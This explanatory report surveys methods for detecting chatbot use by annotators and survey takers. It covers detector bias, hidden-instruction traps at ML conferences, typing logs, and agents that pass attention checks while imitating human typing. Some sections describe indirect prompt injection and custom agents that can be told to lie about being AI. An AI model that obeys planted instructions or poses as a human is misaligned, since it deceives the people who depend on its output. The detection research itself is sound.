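Much of the annotation workforce writes English as a second language. In the best-known study of detector bias, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none by American eighth-graders, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

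Makers of newer classifiers report much lower false-positive rates. Emi and Spero's training data for Pangram included 165,000 texts by English learners but not the 91 TOEFL essays. Pangram flagged none of the TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1% on the TOEFL essays, not counting another 6.6% that it marked as possible AI content.

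Independent evidence on bias against non-native writers is more mixed. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that a carefully built detector need not be biased against them, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which English learners' essays were more likely to be labeled machine-written.

The choice of detector greatly affects the false positive rate. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, drawn from an editing company's archive of 135,389 documents. They treated the manuscripts from 2018–2022 as human-written. On these, the false positive rate was almost zero for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, which is also perplexity-based, and 100% for a detector that ranks how likely each word was. Professional editing by native speakers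 raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%, so better English doesn't reliably protect an honest writer from being flagged. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero.

Length may be a bigger concern for annotators, because the most reassuring figures come from texts longer than most of them write. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. NVIDIA's longest critiques were 250 words. Pangram quotes a false positive rate of 0.02% on non-native English, against Turnitin's 1.4%, for texts of at least 300 words.

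A worker who is wrongly flagged can lose the pay for work already done, and sometimes the job. On crowd platforms, a rejection also lowers the approval rate that other clients use to choose workers. Workers can do little to contest a flag because a detector's score, unlike a plagiarism report, doesn't point to a source that anyone could check. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, someone who submits 50 texts has a 1% chance of at least one wrong flag. At the 1.2% estimated for very short passages, the chance is about 45%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but if a person's natural style triggers the detector, it will flag that person repeatedly.

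### Is reliable detection impossible in principle?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every detector, including ones that nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is 0 if people and models produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. It is also the largest gap that any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. A test with a false positive rate of x can therefore detect at most x + TV of AI texts, or 100% if that is smaller. The area under this limit, as x goes from 0 to 1, gives the highest possible AUROC:

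AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68, and a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models could imitate human writing more closely, which would lower TV until even the best detector was hardly better than guessing.

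The theorem is sound, so the disagreement is about how large TV is. A detector's results give a minimum for TV, because the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates can't exceed it. For Jabarian and Imas's passages, Pangram's results put TV at about 0.97 or more, which leaves room for almost perfect detection. Chatbots' ordinary prose has remained easy to recognise even though chatbots have improved greatly since 2023, presumably because developers train them to give good answers rather than to sound like a random member of the public. The theorem's limit on detection is more likely to matter for proofs, close imitations and one-sentence reasons. However, a low detection rate alone doesn't prove that TV is low, because a better detector might catch more.

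Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text from the same source. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is above zero for a single text and the texts are independent, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially as texts are added. Differences too small to identify the source of one text can therefore identify the source of a large enough collection.

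### Pooling one annotator's submissions

This reply suits annotation well, because a vendor may have hundreds of short texts from each person. Suppose that some feature of style, such as a balanced "while A is clear, B is more thorough" construction, appears in 60% of the reasons that chatbots write and 40% of those that people write. TV for this feature is 0.2. With one reason to go on, a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch only 1.5% of AI-written reasons. If the checker instead counts how often the feature appears across many reasons, and sets the threshold so that about 1% of typical human writers or fewer exceed it, the chance of catching an annotator is:

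| Reasons pooled | Chatbot wrote all of them | Chatbot wrote half | Chatbot wrote a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 67% | 16% | 3% |
| 100 | 96% | 38% | 7% |

As with watermarks, pooling an annotator's texts does little to catch someone who uses AI only occasionally. A real classifier would do better than this example because it combines many features, but the pattern would be similar. The checker should probably score each text separately and add up the scores, rather than join the texts first, because a page of unrelated one-sentence reasons is unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

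Pooling style scores can lead to false accusations because style is habitual. This risk hardly arises with watermarks, which honest annotators match only by chance. Someone who naturally uses the "while A" construction in half of their reasons has exactly the same chance of exceeding the threshold as someone who has a chatbot write half of them. That chance is 16% after 50 reasons and 38% after 100, so more text would make a false accusation more likely and the checker more confident in it. Non-native writers who have learned a few safe phrases and annotators who follow a vendor's template are obviously at risk.

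The calculation goes wrong because it compares each annotator with the average person. A vendor could instead collect supervised writing samples from each annotator when they join and compare their later work with those. This would protect people whose style is unusual but consistent. A change in style could still have an innocent cause, such as new instructions or more practice, and an annotator who had used a chatbot from the start would show a change only if the early samples were their own. None of the audits above tested pooling on annotators' work, so a vendor would have to check the method on people it had watched write before using it to dismiss anyone.

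## Hidden instructions and typing records: catching model use while the work is done

Whoever sets the task can test the finished text for a watermark or a chatbot's style. They can also look for evidence of model use while the annotator works, by hiding instructions in the material or recording how the text is entered. In 2026 a conference used hidden instructions to catch 506 peer reviewers using language models, with a very small and calculable risk of a false match. Crowd platforms already record typing and pasting, but the best-known error rates for this kind of check come from the platform that built it.

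### Hidden instructions at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers, had two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. Policy A banned them, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable, and had agreed not to use a model.

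The organisers checked for violations in four steps:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched for the phrases in the reviews, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

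They caught 795 Policy A reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The rate among Policy A reviews was higher, since the conference total includes Policy B reviews.

The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also expelled 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of those reviewers' work. Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated reviewer, who reviews other people's work in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions, even if their co-authors knew nothing about the reviews.

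Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers found that most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But the method mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and copy its output with little change, and its use was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. So the 1% is a minimum, and nobody knows the detection rate.

### The chance of an innocent match

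The method builds on Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who wanted a test that would not depend on assumptions about how people write. Suppose that the list has N phrases and that an honest review happens to contain k of them. The organisers draw their phrase at random, without regard to the review, so

chance of a false match = k / N

A reviewer with unusual habits may have a higher k, but the checker can count k and skip any review where it is too high. For a batch of reviews, the checker adds up each review's chance of a false match. The sum is the expected number of false matches, and the probability of at least one can't be higher than that.

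The number of false matches depends heavily on the choice of phrases. Rao and colleagues examined 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, written before ChatGPT existed. In one version of their method, the phrase is an invented citation, drawn from 109,989 combinations of a surname and a year. Each review contained 0.032 of these on average, so the expected number of false matches is 10,022 × 0.032 / 109,989, or about 0.003. In another version, the phrase is one of 1,000 rare technical terms. Each review contained 4.6 of these on average, so the expected number is about 46.

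ICML further reduced the risk of false matches by using two phrases. If an honest review contains ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance of it matching one randomly drawn phrase is 1 in 17,000. Over 50,000 such reviews, that would produce about three false matches. The chance of a review matching both phrases is about 1 in 320 million, so the expected number of false matches falls to 0.00016. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

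Invented citations were also the phrases most likely to appear in a review and to survive paraphrasing. When Rao and colleagues hid the instruction in white text, the models they tested included the citation 98.6% of the time. At least 94% of the citations remained after another model paraphrased the review, while a prescribed opening never did.

A match is strong evidence that a model read the PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. It doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the reviewer used a language model at some point, and make no judgement about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

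The calculation also requires the organisers to draw the phrases at random. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid instructions in its papers later in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write, and one reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If every paper had the same ordinary phrases, k / N would not give the false positive rate. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details.

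### What carries over to annotation

This evidence comes from peer review, and annotators may behave differently. The same statistics apply, because they depend on the random draw and not on the kind of writing. Like reviewers, annotators also receive material, write a critique of it and may have agreed not to use a model.

Most of the practical differences make annotation harder to check than reviewing. A reviewer can upload a whole PDF without looking inside it, but an annotator who copies a task from a web page may see the hidden instruction when pasting it into a chatbot, or may copy only part of the task and leave the instruction out. An invented citation can also go unnoticed in a long review but would look very odd in one of NVIDIA's 10-to-50-word reasons.

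A vendor could use less conspicuous phrases and combine the results from many tasks. Suppose it picks one of 20 ordinary openings at random for each task and hides an instruction in the task to use it. An honest annotator will match at most one time in 20 on average, even if they begin every reason the same way. Over 20 reasons, the chance of five or more matches is at most 0.3%. If a chatbot wrote five of the 20 reasons and followed the instruction 80% of the time, the chance of five or more matches would be between 33% and 58%, depending on how often the annotator's own openings were on the list. Pooled watermark or style scores were much worse at catching such occasional users.

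The success rate may not last, though. Hidden instructions exploit a security weakness called indirect prompt injection, which attackers also use to make a model act against its user. Developers have good reason to fix this weakness, and a fix would probably stop a vendor's instructions from working too. A vendor would have to keep testing its instructions on current chatbots, and remove the instructions from the records before using the data for training.

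### Records of copying, pasting and typing

A short program in a web page can log every keystroke, copy, paste and switch to another tab. One such event is weak evidence that someone used a model. In Xu and Malkin's study of Prolific and Mechanical Turk, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% did.

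Xu and Malkin therefore flagged participants who had both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and those who had pasted at least once for every open question. They also looked for labels from a chatbot's buttons in the pasted text. One participant had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer and then deleted them.

Other records were less useful. Participants flagged by these rules or by their own admissions made about as many mouse clicks as the rest. They switched tabs more often, and a rule based on frequent switching agreed with the other evidence for 80% of participants. But a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because only 46 of the 199 participants were under suspicion.

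Some simple open questions worked well as a supplement. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Such answers can support other evidence, but they don't prove model use on their own because people could also give them without a model's help.

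None of this gives an error rate, because Xu and Malkin did not know who had used a model. They had tried to solve this in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 students to use one or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the results to apply to them.

Honest annotators can also leave suspicious typing records. Some write in a separate editor and paste the finished answer, and others dictate because typing is painful or slow. A project can ask people to write in the box provided, but it needs to make exceptions for those who can't.

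The main gap is that an annotator can read a chatbot's answer and type it in by hand. Xu and Malkin doubt that many survey participants do this, because retyping saves no time. That argument is weaker for preference data, where most of the work is reading two long answers and deciding which is better. An annotator who lets a chatbot do that part can type a 30-word reason for the choice in under a minute, and the record will look like ordinary human typing.

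Having many records from the same person may make AI use easier to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use shows up in behaviour across all of a respondent's answers as well as in individual ones. A vendor could compare each annotator's sessions with one another to avoid suspecting everyone who pastes or dictates.

### Prolific's check on written answers

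Prolific introduced an automated version of this approach in May 2025. Its "authenticity check" for written answers examines more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and tab switching. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), an article by a Prolific researcher, reports a precision of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. Prolific says it tested the check internally.

A check with a 0.6% false positive rate can reach 98.7% precision only if at least 31% of the test answers involved AI, according to the precision formula in the first section. That share may be much lower in real studies. If 9% of participants use AI, as keystroke records suggested for Prolific in 2025, at most 94% of flags will be correct. If the share is 1%, as Sehgal and colleagues found across all kinds of submission, at most 63% will be correct. Prolific also tells workers that the check has "98.7% accuracy",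 which is a different measure from precision.

Prolific advises against using the check in studies that have no written answers or need only very short ones, because inauthentic behaviour is harder to detect in short answers. The check also works best with one question per page. Prolific turns it on by default in AI Task Builder, its tool for annotation projects, but warns that the results mean little unless the project meets these conditions.

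### Agents that complete the task themselves

An annotator who uses a chatbot still has to enter its answers by hand. An AI agent can operate the browser, so it can also make the choices and give the ratings itself.

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey-taker from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It attempted 20 attention checks 300 times each and failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The survey-taker typed 17 every time.

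Much smaller models can pass such checks too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on three freely available models on a single computer. The agents passed the survey's attention checks in all 600 runs, which took about three hours. However, the researchers had built the survey themselves, and its page code made the questions easy for software to read.

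Agents are easier to recognise by how they enter an answer. Some paste it, some fill the box without any keystrokes, and others type much faster and more evenly than a person. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. A classifier trained on their typing, scrolling and mouse movements told them apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.999. A commercial system from the web security company Cloudflare detected only one of the seven. However, the classifier was tested on the same agents and tasks it was trained on, and a new agent might behave differently.

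Older detectors can miss AI agents because they only distinguish people from simple automated scripts. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that three such detectors classified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added a separate category for agents, their detectors caught every one. But the human records came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while the agents did other tasks, so some of the difference between the human and agent records may have come from the tasks.

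Prolific added its own check for agents in February 2026. Gordon compared it with other methods on 125 people and 125 agent runs, 25 for each of five agents:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA, Google's bot score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
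| Consistency between paired answers | 30% | 15% |

The perfect score comes from a small sample, and with no errors among 125 people, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Prolific also chose participants with its highest approval ratings, who may be easier to recognise as human than the average worker. One of the five agents was designed to avoid detection, but Prolific built both that agent and the check. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined to collaborate on the research, and pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result.

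Westwood's agent imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing. Its 99.8% pass rate covers only the attention checks, so that figure doesn't show whether a record of the session would have exposed the agent. The independent studies by Wang et al. and Choudhary et al. mostly tested agents that people use for everyday tasks. It is still uncertain how well typing records would identify an agent built to earn money from annotation.

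Asking participants not to use AI, or asking whether they are AI, may be enough to deter or identify ordinary commercial agents. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three of them to fill in a survey, with 270 attempts in total. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed some surveys but refused all 30 in which participants were asked not to use AI, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always admitted to being AI if asked. But someone who builds a custom agent can tell it to lie, as Westwood's results show.

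### Privacy and deception

Full typing records include sentences that the annotator deleted, and records of pasted text may include something private pasted by mistake. Typing rhythm can also help identify a person. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, and paid everyone regardless of what the records showed. They warn against collecting unnecessary data and suggest screen recording only as a last resort. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* adds that researchers must check any method based on internet addresses against EU data protection rules.

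Consent is less meaningful for an annotator who depends on the work than for someone who can skip a five-minute survey. Vendors could reduce the intrusion by storing only the time and length of each paste, but they would lose clues such as the "Ask ChatGPT" text. Prolific tells workers that its check doesn't read their answers.

Workers also need a way to contest mistakes. Prolific has a dispute process for rejected work and says it has a staff member review the case before suspending an account over these flags. Workers may still find it hard to defend themselves if they don't know what triggered the flag. Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, reports that Prolific's customers asked what triggers a flag, but a full answer would also help people avoid detection.

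Hidden instructions involve deception, although they don't require monitoring the worker. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". He had found the hidden text when he converted a PDF to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted the text to manipulate AI reviewers, but he withdrew the flag after finding the same thing in a second paper. An annotator could also mistake a hidden instruction for part of the task, especially if they use a screen reader, which may read the invisible text aloud. Vendors would need to test for this and tell annotators whom to ask.

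Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews that colleagues had pasted from a chatbot. ICML's experience also suggests that the method can work without complete secrecy, since it caught hundreds of people after word had spread. A vendor could state in its contracts that some tasks contain hidden instructions, but not which ones. It would probably catch fewer people that way, but the warning might deter some annotators from using a chatbot.

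## Feedback bought from data vendors: written reasons can be tested, clicks cannot

AI developers buy much of their human feedback from data vendors such as Mercor and Scale AI, which recruit and manage the annotators. Vendors have caught annotators using chatbots, mostly from their writing or from records of their screens. But when an annotator only clicks on the better of two answers, the vendor has no writing to check. It can compare the annotator's choices with a model's, but this is weak evidence of chatbot use because honest annotators differ widely in how often they agree with a model.

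### What vendors have found

The firmest evidence comes from Mercor, because the company has confirmed it. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had been caught using AI to rate the output of AI models. The problem therefore affects ratings as well as prose. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

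It's much less clear how common this is. One anonymous contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so "tons" could mean only a few per cent. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

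An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers of this work from using GPTZero or any other detector, because "They are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. This may be a poor choice, because in the tests described earlier GPTZero wrongly flagged a smaller share of human texts than experienced readers did on average. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since an explanation would help people hide their AI use, though it would also help an honest annotator answer the accusation.

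Scale AI had similar trouble earlier. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation of Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors to a programme for subject experts were submitting gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. Some memos included calls to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have excluded honest people.

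Former contractors told Inc. that many of the offenders still got paid and that some came back by disguising their location. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had removed spam before anything reached customers. It did not dispute in its reply that the documents were real, so the disagreement seems to be about how much bad data got through to Google.

Scale also banned some workers by mistake. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes company files that Business Insider found openly accessible online. Some of the files labelled workers as "cheating", and one listed workers whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The labels don't show how many of these cases involved chatbots.

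In *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, an Albanian news article from July, Benja (2026) reports a New Scientist investigation which found that many people paid to train leading models were using chatbots against company rules. A forum post by Infrapink quotes some of the interviews. "Bob", a pseudonym, said he had secretly used AI for his tasks at Outlier, a platform that Scale owns, before the company promoted him to a job that included catching others. He searched for chatbots in screenshots of workers' desktops, which a program called Hubstaff took at random intervals. He said management wavered between tolerating AI and banning it.

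"Alice", another worker, said that only the "sloppiest" users get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid em dashes and other giveaways. That may work on a hurried reviewer but is less likely to work on a good style classifier, which doesn't depend on a few obvious habits.

Low pay gives annotators a reason to take the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes wages cut to the bare minimum. Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed a data breach at the company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that the breach exposed screenshots.

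### Why a click leaves nothing to test

Suppose an annotator pastes two answers into a chatbot, reads its reply that B is better, and clicks on B. The reply may well carry a watermark, but the vendor never sees the text, so it can't run a watermark test or a style classifier on it. The vendor receives only the choice of B, a single bit that looks the same whoever made the decision.

A more detailed scale doesn't solve this, because it still gives a detector no text from the judge to test. NVIDIA's six-step scale records more about the strength of a preference, but at most 2.6 bits per comparison. The two answers being compared are meant to be written by models, so flagging them as AI-written doesn't show whether a human judged them.

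Screenshots and other session records can still show that an annotator used a chatbot, as Bob's did, unless the annotator used it on a phone. Without such evidence, the vendor can only examine the pattern of choices across many comparisons.

### Can a model pass as one of the annotators?

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether adding a model to a group of human raters changes how well the group agrees. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The test had four steps:

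1. They calculated alpha for a group of people who had rated the same 100 items.
2. They replaced one person's ratings with those of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated alpha again. They repeated this for each person in turn.
3. They set a margin for how much difference would be negligible, based on how much alpha differed between two separate groups of people.
4. They tested whether the average change fell within that margin. A small p-value means that it did.

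The model passed the test on film ratings, with a p-value of 0.004. Average alpha was 0.199 both with and without the model's ratings, and fell to 0.164 when random ratings replaced a person's. An alpha of 0.199 means that people agree little about films, which makes the test easier for a model to pass.

The model failed the test on the truthfulness of politicians' statements about COVID-19, with a p-value of 0.155. This means only that the evidence was too weak to show that the change was negligible, not that a vendor could have spotted the model. Average alpha was 0.100 with the model and 0.098 without it. Random ratings lowered alpha to 0.090 but, oddly, came closer to passing than the model did. Replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly affects the average, so this method is poorly suited to finding an individual cheat.

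The distribution of ratings was more revealing because GPT-4o mini, unlike the human raters, mostly chose the middle category and avoided calling statements simply true or false. A vendor that uses a graded scale could look for the same pattern. But a cautious person may also favor the middle, another model may not, and the check can't be used when raters choose between two answers with no middle option.

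Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people with a wider range of models. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about taxes or used moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 models followed the same written instructions.

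Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. They disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did, on both the easier and the harder tasks, so a worker who secretly used a recent model would probably have looked like one of the better workers. A vendor that promotes people for agreeing with its experts could end up promoting workers who use chatbots.

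These were classification tasks with written rules, so preferences between chatbot answers might give different results. But one problem probably applies to both. The best cases for catching someone who copies a model's choices are those where people disagree but the model always gives the same answer. Nakamura and colleagues found that models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided people, and that most models were more likely to change their answer on those texts after a small change to the prompt. Since a vendor doesn't know which model or prompt an annotator used, it can't easily predict what the model would have answered.

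### How many choices a comparison needs

A vendor could run its own chatbot on the same pairs of answers and look for annotators who agree with it unusually often. Suppose that honest annotators agree with the chatbot 73% of the time, which is about how often OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another, and that an annotator who delegates work to a chatbot agrees with it 80% of the time. If p₀ is the first rate and p₁ the second, a test with a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate needs about this many labels:

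n = [2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 2.33 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 1% and the 80%. The result is about 380 labels, and the vendor would flag anyone who agreed with its chatbot on more than about 78% of them.

An agreement rate of 80% could come from someone who delegates every choice to a different chatbot, or from someone who delegates about a quarter of them to the same chatbot that the vendor uses. In the second case, the number of labels needed depends heavily on the share delegated:

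| Choices delegated to the vendor's own chatbot | Agreement with it | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 15 |
| Half | 86.5% | about 95 |
| A quarter | 79.8% | about 410 |
| A tenth | 75.7% | about 2,700 |

The same comparison is much better at finding people who don't try. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who chose at random would agree with the chatbot half the time, and about 40 labels would be enough to notice. About a dozen would be enough to notice someone who always picked the answer they thought was worse.

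The calculation for delegated work has a serious flaw, though, because the 1% false positive rate applies only to an honest annotator who agrees with the chatbot exactly 73% of the time. A careful worker who agrees 77% of the time has about a 28% chance of being flagged after 380 labels, and about a 71% chance after 1,000. One who agrees 80% of the time looks exactly like the person the vendor is trying to catch. As with pooled style scores, collecting more data makes these false accusations more likely.

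Honest people can differ by more than the seven-point gap in the example. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students choose between two model-written answers to each of 300 Chinese prompts, with ties allowed. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 79%, 89% and 84% of the pairs, a ten-point range.

The second student also agreed with another model, DeepSeek V2.5, on 90% of the pairs, but with the other two students on only 79% and 80%. If a vendor had compared annotators with DeepSeek and used the three students' average to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, it would have flagged anyone who agreed with DeepSeek on more than 89% of the pairs, including this student.

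Other results from the same study are more encouraging for vendors. Most pairs of models agreed more than 90% of the time, so a vendor might not need to know which chatbot an annotator used. If someone who delegates everything agrees with the vendor's chatbot 93% of the time, and the average honest annotator does so 84% of the time, the test needs only about 140 labels. But someone like the second student would still have about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged, and annotators who delegate only occasionally would still be hard to detect.

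Comparing annotators with their own earlier work would allow for such differences, provided that the early work was honest and the task stayed the same. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one of their tasks, the students' agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with the students more. Honest annotators can therefore move towards a model's choices because the vendor has improved its guidelines, and a vendor that ignored this might suspect all of them.

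A vendor can get better evidence by hiding an instruction in each task that tells any chatbot to prefer A or B, chosen at random. Honest annotators wouldn't see the instruction, so their answers would match it half the time, however they judge. If a chatbot followed the instruction 80% of the time and otherwise matched it by chance, an annotator who used the chatbot for every task would match 90% of the time. Over 20 tasks, flagging annotators with 16 or more matches would catch about 96% of those who did this and wrongly flag about 0.6% of honest ones.

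This is far more efficient than looking for unusual agreement, and it doesn't penalise people whose taste resembles a model's. But the 80% figure comes from conferences' experience with hidden phrases, and chatbots may be less likely to follow an instruction to favour one answer. The method also deliberately corrupts the choices of anyone who delegates, so the vendor would have to discard the test tasks. It shares the other weaknesses of hidden instructions.

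### Asking for a reason

The usual remedy is to make annotators explain each choice, as NVIDIA did. This gives the vendor text to test, though the vendor may have to pool many short reasons from the same person. A reviewer can also check each reason against the two answers. Someone who clicked at random would have to invent a plausible reason, and a reason that mentions a mistake neither answer contains is suspicious whoever wrote it.

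However, the vendor wants to know who made the choice, and the test shows only who wrote the reason:

| Who chose | Who wrote the reason | What a reliable text test would find |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Annotator | Human text |
| Annotator | Chatbot | AI text, although a person chose |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | AI text |
| Chatbot | Annotator | Human text, although a chatbot chose |

Suppose a chatbot made the choice in 300 of 1,000 records. In 200 of these, the annotator pasted in the chatbot's reason, and in the other 100 the annotator wrote the reason themselves. In another 100 records, the annotator made the choice but had a chatbot write the reason, perhaps because English is not their first language. A test that catches 80% of AI-written reasons and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag about 247 records. In about 86 of those, more than a third, a person made the choice. A chatbot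 made the choice in about 139 of the 753 records left, or about 18%.

Removing flagged records would therefore reduce the share of delegated choices from 30% to 18%, but it would also remove some honest ones. A vendor that cares mainly about the choices could instead question the annotators whose records were flagged. Some would have used a chatbot only for phrasing, although those who had delegated the choice could claim the same.

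The benefit could disappear once annotators know about the test. If everyone who delegated a choice to a chatbot started writing the reason in their own words, the test would flag only about three of those 300 records. This would take little effort, since they could read the chatbot's explanation, close the window and type "B is more accurate about the dates and easier to follow".

Asking for more detail makes it harder, but only up to a point, for annotators to pass off a chatbot's choices as their own. A vendor might require them to quote the sentence that decided their choice, but a chatbot can find that too. The vendor might also supervise some of the choices and check whether accuracy drops. But a supervised hour might cover only 20 or 30 comparisons, which is far too few to detect a drop from 80% to 73%.

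The vendor would probably learn more from a short conversation with a rater about a few past choices. A rater who never read the answers would struggle to defend a preference between them, but one who read both, asked a chatbot and was persuaded by it could still defend the choice. The vendor would have to decide whether that choice counts as the human judgement it paid for.

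## Benchmark questions and leaderboard votes

Each benchmark item pairs a question with a reference answer or a rubric. A developer who buys preference data can tolerate some bad records among thousands of good ones. Errors in a benchmark do more harm, because every model answers the same questions and a wrong reference answer lowers the scores of the models that answer correctly.

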